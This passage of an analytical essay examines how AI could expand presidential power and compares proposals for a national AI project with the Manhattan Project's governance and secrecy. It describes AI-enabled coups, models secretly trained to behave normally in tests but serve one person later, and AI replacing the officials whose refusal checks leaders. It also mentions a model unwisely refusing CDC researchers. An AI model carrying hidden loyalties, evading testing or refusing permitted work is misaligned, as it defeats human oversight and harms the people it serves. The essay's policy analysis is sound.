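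Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company, as evidence that such systems exist. The company's "Smart Propaganda System" monitors millions of posts a day and generates personalised replies. He says the Chinese government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. Taiwan is the better comparison for the United States because opponents there can respond publicly. The system's use in an election does not show that it changed the result.

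### A model of the president's wishes

Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein points out that this has been impossible in practice, whatever the courts said, because one person can't supervise nearly three million employees. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

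AI could change that. An administration would first use it to read officials' emails, memos and messages. It would then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts to predict what he would want. Agencies would have to run memos and recommendations past this model, which would flag departures from his priorities. Finally, the model would supply opinions on matters he has never considered. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious presidents could follow only 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could also be used to decide on a wetlands permit, the labelling of organic food or rural broadband. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it where he disagreed.

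The first step has a precedent. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees to offer them deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, sorted the replies with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. After a later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential. He infers that the same tools could be used to look for dissent or disloyalty, which is plausible, though he does not claim that DOGE did so.

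His final step has a conceptual problem, because a president who has never thought about organic labels has no view for the model to predict. The model's answer therefore depends on its training and on the staff who check it. Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded discussion with Rozenshtein, describes such a system as a presidential "oracle" that could change how superiors and subordinates relate within government. The people who maintain the oracle might gain more from it than the president would. Officials would find it hard to object that a decision wasn't really his, and he would see only a sample of the decisions.

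Courts have justified presidential control partly by noting that the whole nation elects the president. Voters can hold him responsible for choices he made or delegated to someone he can name, but their case is less clear when software attributes to him a choice he never heard of. Rozenshtein also rejects the justification, and thinks delay, dissent and professional independence in the bureaucracy protect against tyranny.

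### What agencies were doing in 2026

Rozenshtein says that all of this is possible with existing tools or will be within a few years, which are two different claims. He can point to working components in each case, but nobody has yet joined them into the system he describes.

| Mechanism | In use, according to Rozenshtein | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect enforcement | Face recognition by federal and state police; databases linked across dozens of agencies | A system that finds every violator and starts every case |
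| Information dominance | China's automated propaganda | An American president using similar tools at home |
| Central control | AI that sorts federal employees' emails | A model of the president's wishes that screens decisions in every agency |

Rozenshtein says that in Project Maven, the Pentagon's video analysis programme, 20 people with AI do work that used to take 2,000. If that is right, the programme needs the cooperation of 1,980 fewer people. But his figure covers one kind of work, and analysing video is easier to automate than negotiating with a state governor.

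Federal use of AI had spread widely by 2026. The White House budget office had ordered agencies in April 2025 to adopt AI faster. A year later the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But the inventory counts every project equally, whether it summarises meetings or selects people for investigation.

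AI had not yet replaced large numbers of federal employees. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) wrote in May that it would replace federal workers "sooner or later", under this administration or a future one. So Rozenshtein's components exist, but presidents still depend on most of the people they depended on before.

### Seizing power without accomplices

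Rozenshtein describes a president who gains power mostly within existing law. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers an illegal seizure of power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to take buildings and officials to keep the country running. The report argues that once AI surpasses people across most kinds of work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power without either, including in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

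The first risk is AI that is loyal to one leader. A government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey whoever is at the top. These systems, including military robots, would have to do enough of the work that human refusal no longer mattered. The government would also have to deploy them without making them put the law above the leader. A president is well placed to do this because he already commands the institutions that would use the AI. The change could look innocent at first, since armies normally want obedience to the chain of command.

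Another risk is secret loyalty. Someone who controls a model's development could train it to behave normally in tests but serve him later, for instance after the armed forces had put it into their robots. An AI that helped to design its successors might pass the loyalty on to them. The scheme depends on testers failing to detect the loyalty and on few people seeing enough of the training to expose it. The head of an AI company could do this more easily than a president could, at least while companies build the models. If a government took over the laboratories, its own officials would gain that opportunity.

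The last factor is exclusive access to exceptional abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy. A few people inside a leading project could use these to gather power before anyone else could respond. The risk depends on a large and lasting lead. In late 2026, the best free models trailed the leading ones by months. That is reassuring unless AI begins to accelerate its own development, which could make a few months matter much more.

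These assumptions are demanding, and federal use of AI in 2026 does not come close to meeting them. But the argument does not depend on all three factors. Loyal AI soldiers could make a coup possible even if every country had equally good models, because a president's domestic opponents would not have such soldiers.

### How much the obstacles protect

Unreliable AI is a poor tool for governing. Rozenshtein says that the best facial recognition is more than 99.9 percent accurate, but a system with exactly 99.9 percent accuracy would still misidentify 100,000 people if it checked 100 million. Mistakes on that scale would bring lawsuits and anger voters. They would frustrate a president who wanted precise control, but would matter less to one who mainly wanted to frighten people. DOGE did not wait for the best technology, and used Llama 2 to read the employees' replies when the model was about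 a year and a half old.

Judges can block an unlawful programme, as Judge Lin did when she stopped most of the measures against Anthropic. But they tend to defer to the president on national security, and they rely on executive officials to carry out their orders. The states are a stronger obstacle to a takeover. States and cities employ most American police officers and run elections, and the Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't compel their officers to administer federal programmes. AI could help federal agents find people without local cooperation, but the agents would still have to make the arrests.

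Agencies also adopt technology slowly, which gives Congress time to write rules. But that protection is temporary, and a president can shorten the delay by order, as the budget office's instruction showed. Automation might even weaken his control. The Washington Examiner's headline suggests that it is making the bureaucracy "unfireable", the opposite of what Rozenshtein expects. A president can dismiss an official who ignores him, but an agency may be unable to quickly replace software that its work depends on.

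Congress, courts, journalists and citizens can also use AI. A committee with a few dozen staff could have a model search a million pages of agency records for illegal decisions. A person who received an automated penalty could use one to write an appeal, and enough appeals would slow the agency down. This reduces the president's advantage in reading and writing, but not his advantage in information or force. A model can't read records that the executive withholds, and using one doesn't give Congress control of the army. The president can also act without the agreement that legislators need from each other.

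AI could preserve refusal as a check on the president if models declined unlawful orders. Current models already refuse some requests, though not always wisely, as when Claude turned away researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model that applied the law well could be harder to intimidate than an official who fears losing a salary and pension. It could also enforce a rule such as Schlesinger's more reliably than a private request to four-star generals. But the model would have to recognise an unlawful order even when the president's lawyers had approved it, and developers would have to build in the refusal beforehand. A president who wanted obedience could also have his staff train the refusals out of an open-weight model, if he accepted one a few months behind the best.

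## How the Manhattan Project was governed

Officials can refuse to help with a plan only if they know what it is. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the Department of Energy, reports that the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and that many of them learned they had been building an atomic bomb only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Most members of Congress did not know about the bomb before then either.

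### Who decided

Franklin Roosevelt made a few decisions about the bomb and left the rest to others. On 9 October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. Bush sent him an encouraging report in late November. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten note saying "OK" and advising Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

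Three small committees did most of the supervising, and none of them included a member of Congress.

| Committee | Formed | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Policy Group | 1941 | Vice President Henry Wallace, Henry Stimson, George Marshall, Bush, and James Conant, president of Harvard | Broad policy |
| Military Policy Committee | September 1942 | One representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office | Supervising General Groves |
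| Interim Committee | May 1945 | Stimson, Bush, Conant, the future secretary of state James Byrnes and others, with four physicists as advisers | Use of the bomb and postwar policy |

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account that the government published days after Hiroshima, reports that the Top Policy Group left international relations to Roosevelt. It also notes that records of the period often omitted plutonium, and even the bomb itself, for security reasons. An investigator with every file would still have had trouble working out what the committees had decided.

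The project's leaders gave it to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army could best keep it secret, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Groves took command on 17 September. Within two days he had moved to acquire the Tennessee site that his predecessor had hesitated to buy, and had obtained a higher priority for scarce materials. The Army organisation he commanded, the Manhattan District, wrote in its history (1947) that the pace of the work depended largely on such priorities.

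On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants, a decision Gosling considers inevitable after the smaller, earlier commitments. Roosevelt could have stopped the project at any time, but he had little to do with running it. Secrecy probably gave Groves more day-to-day freedom than it gave the president, because Groves could count on funding as long as the White House supported him.

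Such a small group of supervisors could also miss important decisions. In autumn 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton started building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports field in Chicago without telling Groves or the scientific committee that oversaw the work. When they found out in November, they worried about a runaway chain reaction in a crowded city. Groves and several scientists spent a few days checking the calculations before they let Compton continue, and no one in Chicago's government had a say.

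### How Congress paid for it

The government's first payment for the research was $6,000, in February 1940. By the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion.

In December 1942, Bush recommended in *Present Status and Future Program* (1942) that Roosevelt include at least $315 million for the project in his estimates to Congress early the next year. The War Department instead drew the money from funds that Congress had voted under other headings. Some came from the Army Corps of Engineers budget and some from a fund called "Expediting Production", as Under Secretary of War Patterson explained to Stimson in February 1945 in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945).

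By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month. Stimson and a few others asked congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill, again under "expediting production", and to prevent debate about it. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the New York Times, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight legislators knew. One senator learned of the secret meeting by phone an hour beforehand and was told not to let his staff know where he was going. Edmondson searched the records of both chambers' floor debates and found that nobody had questioned the item, which was more than a third of the project's total cost.

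A few other legislators knew of a secret project but not what it was for. Patterson had mentioned it in general terms to a House appropriations subcommittee in closed sessions. In February 1945 he told another subcommittee that the War Department had spent $1.2 billion on it. He declined to answer several further questions, and the members did not object.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who regularly looked for waste at military sites, was harder to satisfy. He had wanted to visit the project a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. Now, days before a House debate on the project's funding, he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him that it had been indiscreet even to dictate a letter about the project to a stenographer, and that he, Patterson, did not know the nature of the project himself. Patterson then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough account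 of what the Army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with Truman's approval. Groves later wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns that some of Groves's claims should be treated with caution. Engel's experience suggests that Congress still had some power over the project, because one stubborn member could threaten to discuss it in public. But Engel used that power to get information about roads and houses, because he didn't know there was a more important question to ask.

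Truman had been suspicious too. As a senator, he led a committee investigating waste in war production, and it decided to inspect the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman still learned part of the secret, and in July 1943 he wrote to a friend that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. But the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018) recounts that nobody briefed him properly during his 82 days as vice president, and that he had to be told about the project after Roosevelt died. Stimson and Groves explained it to him in a 45-minute meeting on 25 April 1945.

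Wallace, Truman's predecessor as vice president, had sat on the Top Policy Group. Knowledge of the bomb therefore depended on whom Roosevelt chose to tell. For nearly three months, Truman was next in line for the presidency but knew less about the bomb than a few legislators did.

Edmondson relays the journalist Tim Weiner's theory that the 1944 item was the first "black budget", meaning secret spending hidden under a harmless name. Aftergood (2014) also sees the project as a template for later secret programmes, including the practice of telling Congress as little as possible. This supports Garry Wills's argument that later presidents copied the project's methods. The evidence would be stronger if later officials had said they were copying the project, since a government with secret programmes to fund might have invented the black budget anyway.

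### Private contractors in public plants

The government owned the plants but hired companies to build and run them. Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which separated the form of uranium needed for a bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford.

DuPont did not want to take on plutonium production. Its managers told Groves in 1942 that nobody knew whether a chain reaction would work, and that the chance of mass production by 1945 was low. Groves appealed to their patriotism, and the company finally agreed to work for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, while the government protected it against liability. The government also kept control of the project's discoveries through patents, according to the Manhattan District's volume on the subject.

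Contractors strongly influenced engineering. DuPont built the Hanford reactors with more fuel tubes than the design required, which some scientists criticized as too cautious. When the first reactor shut itself down in September 1944 because a by-product was absorbing neutrons, the extra tubes held enough additional fuel to keep it running. But no contractor could decide what the government did with the plutonium. The Interim Committee met executives from four companies on 1 June 1945, and Gosling reports that the meeting strengthened the committee's belief that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in production facilities.

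DuPont could not have sold plutonium to anyone else, and it didn't want to stay in the business after the war. It therefore had little reason to resist government control, unlike a company that expects to earn most of its income from the technology.

### Germany drops out of the race

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe found that the Germans were nowhere near one, but work on the American bomb continued at full speed. That winter Groves proposed two more uranium facilities for the war against Japan, though they would not be finished until February 1946.

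Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up its bomb project. In an account published four decades later, he wrote that security officers had suspected he planned to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he had agreed to tell his colleagues he was leaving for personal reasons. He also recalled Groves saying at a dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Only Rotblat reported that remark, but Groves told a hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after taking charge of the project.

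The scientists' main reason for hurrying had disappeared, but the project's leaders had other reasons, so the continued work does not show that they had lost control. They had never promised to stop if Germany was no longer a threat. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, and by August 1944 Groves and Marshall thought Japan was the probable target.

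Still, nobody outside the project could ask whether those other reasons were good enough. Congress did not know it was paying for a bomb, so it could not reconsider when circumstances changed. Unlike Richardson's resignation during Watergate, Rotblat's departure did not alert anyone outside the project, or even most of his colleagues.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

On 31 May 1945, members of the Interim Committee discussed over lunch whether the United States could demonstrate the bomb to Japan without attacking a city. They decided against a demonstration because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane, or they might move prisoners of war into the area. The committee recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

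Compton then briefed the project's scientists in Chicago. In June, a group led by the physicist James Franck replied with a report arguing that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon somewhere uninhabited would make an arms race inevitable unless countries agreed on international control. The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers disagreed because they did not think a demonstration would make Japan surrender. On 21 June the committee repeated its recommendation.

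Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, tried to reach Truman directly. In July he and 69 others signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless he had made the terms of surrender public in detail and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels to Groves, who held it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman, who was at the Potsdam conference, did not see it before Hiroshima.

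Advisers who understood the physics considered the Franck Report's main proposal and rejected it, which is how governments often treat expert dissent. The handling of the Szilard petition suggests a more serious problem of control, because General Groves, who delayed it, was in charge of the project it challenged.

Truman might have rejected the petition anyway. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms for Japan, and Japan refused them. Truman could have said that this met the petitioners' condition, although the terms left the emperor's future unclear. But a president who has sole authority to decide needs to hear objections, and Truman had no way of knowing that Groves was holding one back.

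### A British veto that Congress did not know about

Roosevelt had already accepted a limit on his power over the bomb. On 19 August 1943, he and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement. The United States and Britain promised never to use atomic weapons against each other, and not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent. They also agreed not to share information about the weapons with third parties unless both approved. Roosevelt did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, and Congress did not know it existed.

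On paper, the British prime minister could veto the president's use of the bomb, but Congress could not. Britain consented on 4 July 1945, at a joint committee meeting in Washington. We don't know how strong the veto was, because Churchill didn't want to use it. Britain depended on American help to finish the war, so refusing would also have been difficult.

Roosevelt did not always tell his own advisers what he had agreed with Churchill. In September 1944 the two men signed another memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Gosling writes that Bush learned of it when Roosevelt asked him for a briefing several days later. Bush feared that Roosevelt would commit the country to a full exchange of information with Britain without consulting his atomic experts, and that leaving out the Russians might lead to an arms race.

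Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised Britain when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off most nuclear cooperation between the two countries. Leading senators learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947 and were furious that it let a foreign government block the use of American weapons. In January 1948, the two countries replaced it with an arrangement that did not require British consent. The British veto had lasted only while almost nobody knew about it, and no legislator had had a chance to defend it.

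### From the May–Johnson bill to the McMahon Act

The Interim Committee also drafted a bill to replace the wartime project with a nine-member commission that would have a strong military presence. The government would keep control of nuclear research. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored the bill, and on 3 October 1945 Truman called on Congress to pass it quickly. Groves, Bush and Conant testified in favour.

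The bill appalled many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge. They had put up with military control during the war but expected to exchange ideas freely in peacetime, and the bill threatened up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaches of security. Others, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The opponents organised and lobbied in Washington. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a procedural manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew.

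Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee with himself as chairman. On 20 December he introduced a bill for a commission of full-time civilians. Groves objected to its weak security rules and to civilian custody of the weapons. He also thought more eminent people would agree to serve if the work were part-time. The Senate passed an amended version in June 1946, and the House passed it in July by 265 to 79.

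The scientists won on civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, although the Act gave the armed forces a liaison committee. They did much worse on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed Congress that February, and the final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

Scientists from the same laboratories had failed to influence the use of the bomb a few months earlier. In October 1945 they were no better organised than Groves, who had far more influence in Washington. But they could now speak in public, and Congress was considering a bill that it could delay, amend or replace. Ambitious members such as McMahon had reason to listen to them.

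### Whether speed required secrecy

The Manhattan Project had several advantages that another government project might lack. Congress had declared war, so it was voting huge sums under vague headings, and few members wanted to obstruct the Army. The product was well defined, since the bomb had to explode and fit into an aircraft. Physicists knew most of the basic science of fission by 1942, although much of the engineering remained uncertain. In July 1944, Los Alamos had to abandon its simpler design for a plutonium bomb. The weapon had no commercial market. Once the war ended, the case for running the programme under emergency arrangements quickly weakened. Groves stayed in charge until the new commission took over on 1 January 1947.

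Much of the project's speed came from spending money to save time. Groves built plants for several methods of making bomb material before anyone knew which would work, and he skipped the pilot plants that engineers normally use to find mistakes. This gamble caused problems at Oak Ridge, where the first electromagnetic units leaked and shorted out, and began working together four months late. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. All this required money, high priority and a commander who could make quick decisions, but Congress could have been told what it was funding.

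Secrecy caused some delays. The Navy had been working on another way to enrich uranium, but Groves did not follow its progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then ordered a plant at Oak Ridge and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. At Los Alamos, a purchasing system designed to hide the laboratory's purpose delayed supplies.

Gosling thinks secrecy helped the project on balance, because it let managers ignore ordinary politics. The best evidence for his view is from December 1942, when Roosevelt approved $500 million although no method had produced enough material for a bomb. A fully informed Congress might have demanded less spending. By 1944 this argument was weaker, because the congressional leaders who were told the secret agreed to fund the project, as did subcommittee members who were told only part of it. But officials had chosen whom to tell and what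 to say, so the agreement of these members doesn't prove that all of Congress would have agreed.

Officials could have told a small committee of legislators from the start what the money was for and let it question them in private. This would have carried some risk. One of the legislators who knew in 1944 apparently told a reporter, and Speaker Sam Rayburn persuaded the reporter not to publish. But the project already had more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to Aftergood, and a dozen legislators would have added little to the risk of leaks from a workforce of 130,000.

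The case for consulting Congress is strongest for the decision to use the bomb. The attack on Hiroshima came 67 days after the Interim Committee's meeting of 31 May. In that time, the legislators who already knew the secret could have debated the bomb's use in private without delaying work at the plants.

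## Proposals for a national AI project and what they take from the Manhattan Project

Since 2023, Americans who want the government to lead on AI have often called for a new Manhattan Project. The original combined secrecy, public money, private contractors and a race against an enemy. Each proposal includes only some of these elements, and the proposals differ in which ones they include.

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond proposed a project devoted to safety. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a far larger one in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a race to AGI. A year later Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed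 up scientific research.

| | Who owns the models | Who commands them | What Congress does | Wartime feature borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's safety project | Companies, except models the government trains for itself | Companies, with officials overseeing the riskiest work | Pays | Government sites staffed with industry's experts |
| Aschenbrenner's "Project" | Probably a joint venture of companies and government | A government chain of command | Votes trillions of dollars and confirms key officials | Merged talent at a secure site |
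| The commission's AGI programme | Probably companies | Left open | Funds contracts lasting several years | A race, with first call on supplies |
| Genesis Mission | Companies keep theirs | Companies, and the department for its own systems | Funds the department | The name and the national laboratories |

None of these proposals would give the government complete control of AI, though the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came close to giving it complete control of nuclear technology. Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs can't be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction.

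### What three of the projects would change

Hammond would leave most commercial AI alone. Companies training models somewhat more powerful than the current best would disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights closed. The largest training runs could take place only in government-owned data centres disconnected from outside networks. The government would compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety there, under a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy.

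Hammond also wants the government to train models that no company would pay for, including some that may be dangerous, so that researchers discover the dangers years before such models become cheap. This could create the danger it is meant to study, but he accepts that risk because he would rather meet an unfriendly AI under controlled conditions. His essay gives less attention to the proposal that matters most for the presidency, which is that the government would train models for its own agencies on its own machines. He sees this as a hedge against corporate power, but an agency with its own frontier model would no longer have to worry about a supplier refusing, as Anthropic did.

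The commission made its AGI programme the first of 32 recommendations. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it asked Congress for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI programmes a "DX" rating, the highest priority for scarce supplies. General Groves relied on a similar rating, AAA (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). The commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy, Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters. The following February, it was still pressing lawmakers to set up the programme, according to Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

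The contract clause would give the executive more freedom than it may appear to. Congress would know what it was funding, unlike in 1944, but once officials had signed multiyear contracts, a later Congress that changed its mind could withhold less money through the annual budget. The priority rating would let officials decide whose orders for chips and power equipment were filled first.

The order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It requires the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use them to train models and AI agents for research. The administration widened the mission in 2026, but the AI companies stayed private and kept control of their own models. Trump announced the mission publicly, and it is not aimed at building one particular weapon.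 It therefore lacks most of what Garry Wills blames for the growth of presidential power, although it adds to the computing power that the executive branch controls directly.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation. He thinks officials will not leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understand what it could do. He doesn't expect them to seize the laboratories outright. The government might work with the companies as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily", and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He notes that this arrangement would still be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

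He writes that "we probably shouldn't repeat" the wartime secrecy towards Congress. But he also offers the Quebec Agreement as a possible model for cooperation with allies. The agreement gave Britain a veto, which did not last long after leading senators discovered it. Allies who want a lasting say in an American project would therefore need Congress to approve their role openly.

He expected the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28", a period that has only just begun, so the forecast can't be proved wrong until the end of 2028. By early December 2026 there was little sign of a merger. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* new models from OpenAI and Google that same week. Sam Altman has said it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders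 Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

Aschenbrenner was more accurate about the government's growing interest, predicting that frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, would draw in the national security agencies. Mowshowitz writes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that during 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding who could use the most powerful model, while the intelligence agencies fought it for control of the process. Deciding who can use a model gives officials some control without owning or funding a laboratory, which may reduce the pressure for a merger.

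*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, gives a reason why the government might not take over the AI industry. The bomb depended on a few hard steps that the state could own and keep secret. If AGI is a general-purpose technology, the armed forces can keep their own uses of it secret and leave the industry alone. Most military technologies work this way. For example, the government can keep parts of a fighter jet secret without owning every company that makes aluminium.

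This argument would be much weaker if one model could design weapons, break into networks and plan campaigns with little further work, because building the model would then be the hard step.

### Whether only a state can pay

A national AI project would make sense if the work were more expensive or risky than companies would accept. This was the case with the Manhattan Project in 1942, when DuPont joined only on the condition that the government cover its costs and liabilities.

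Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project at its peak cost 0.4 percent of American output, or about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026. That is 2.4 percent of 2025 output, which was about $30.5 trillion, and about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

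The four companies spend some of that money abroad or on things like Amazon's warehouses, but the figure leaves out other companies that are building data centres. Even if only a sixth of the four companies' spending went on AI in the United States, that amount would match the Manhattan Project's peak.

The gap looks even wider if we adjust the project's total cost for inflation but not for economic growth. Hammond uses $24 billion in 2023 dollars, which the four companies would spend in about 12 days. Share of output is the fairer measure because it reflects how much of the country's effort the project took up.

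The claim that only a state can pay is therefore false at the present scale, but it could become true later. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That is more than the four companies together plan to spend in 2026, and they would have to agree to share the cost. A state could also pay for work with little commercial value, such as Hammond's safety experiments.

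Private investment also depends on expected sales. If the government reserved the best models for itself, investors would lose much of their reason to build data centres, and Congress might have to provide the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expects.

A national AI project that costs the government little may be dangerous because the president would have less need to involve Congress. Roosevelt's officials needed Congress to fund the Manhattan Project, which is why Henry Stimson had to take congressional leaders into his confidence in 1944. If companies paid for a "voluntary" merger themselves, a president could direct it without asking Congress for a special appropriation, and Congress would lose the one power that forced wartime officials to tell it anything about their project.

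### The case for a single project

Supporters of a single project argue first that it would better protect against theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic make it plausible. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can provide the vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres needed to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. He considers this enough to justify a single project.

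A merger could also reduce racing. If five companies are close together and one stops to investigate a warning sign, the other four may overtake it. A single project would face only foreign rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether a merger is wise, but describes the advantage of a single set of thresholds for pausing that no domestic competitor could undercut.

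If the merged project had a larger lead over China, it could use some of that lead to work on safety. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's AI chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. If spending also reached about $244 billion a year, they thought a project could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by the end of 2027. As a share of national output, that spending would match the Apollo programme's peak and be twice the Manhattan Project's. The training would take about 27 million of the chips that were standard at the time and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Their July 2025 calculation assumes three years of heavy investment, so a project that began now would miss the 2027 date.

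Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which the project's safety measurements look ambiguous and a three-month delay might clarify them, but new intelligence suggests that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doubts that a regulator could handle such a choice and wants a chain of command instead. A larger lead would help in this case, but a merger would settle little because the race with China would continue.

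Aschenbrenner also argues that the government is safer than a company's chief executive because courts, laws and customs have restrained it for centuries. He counts generals who refuse illegal orders among these checks. But elsewhere in the essay he warns that the head of an AI company could stage a coup without employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose forces relied on AI could also stage one without soldiers' cooperation, so Aschenbrenner can't assume that the old checks on presidents will survive automation.

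### Why one project might concentrate too much power

Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, have made the most careful comparison of one Western AI project with several. They conclude that centralising, either by merging the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leader, would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call this a very uncertain guess.

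They agree that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could slow several companies at once. Competitors also have reasons to scrutinise each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

A single national project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling compute might extend the American lead, which would leave more time for caution later. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal American model weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

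It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would be a more valuable target. The government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, without merging them. Davidson and Hadshar say they are not security experts.

They are more confident that power would become more concentrated, for several reasons:

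- A merged project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no Western competitor with the skill and the incentive to expose its abuses.
- It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have worse AI.
- It would probably work more closely with the White House. There is only one president, with limited time, and he can involve himself more deeply in one project than in five.
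- With fewer independent experts watching, someone could more easily train a secret loyalty into the models.

In the worst case, they write, a small group could use the project to take over the government, and explosive economic growth could make its rule permanent. Someone other than the president could lead such a group. Groves's day-to-day freedom in running the Manhattan Project suggests that the head of an AI project could also gain a great deal of power.

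A well-designed project could reduce these risks. For instance, it might do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its models only because policy required it, and officials can change policy. They have also seen no convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

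They list several ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure more than one project, regulators might fail to slow the companies, or China might be unable to keep up. Losing control of AI might also be a greater danger than concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10 percent, and a reader with a much higher estimate could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

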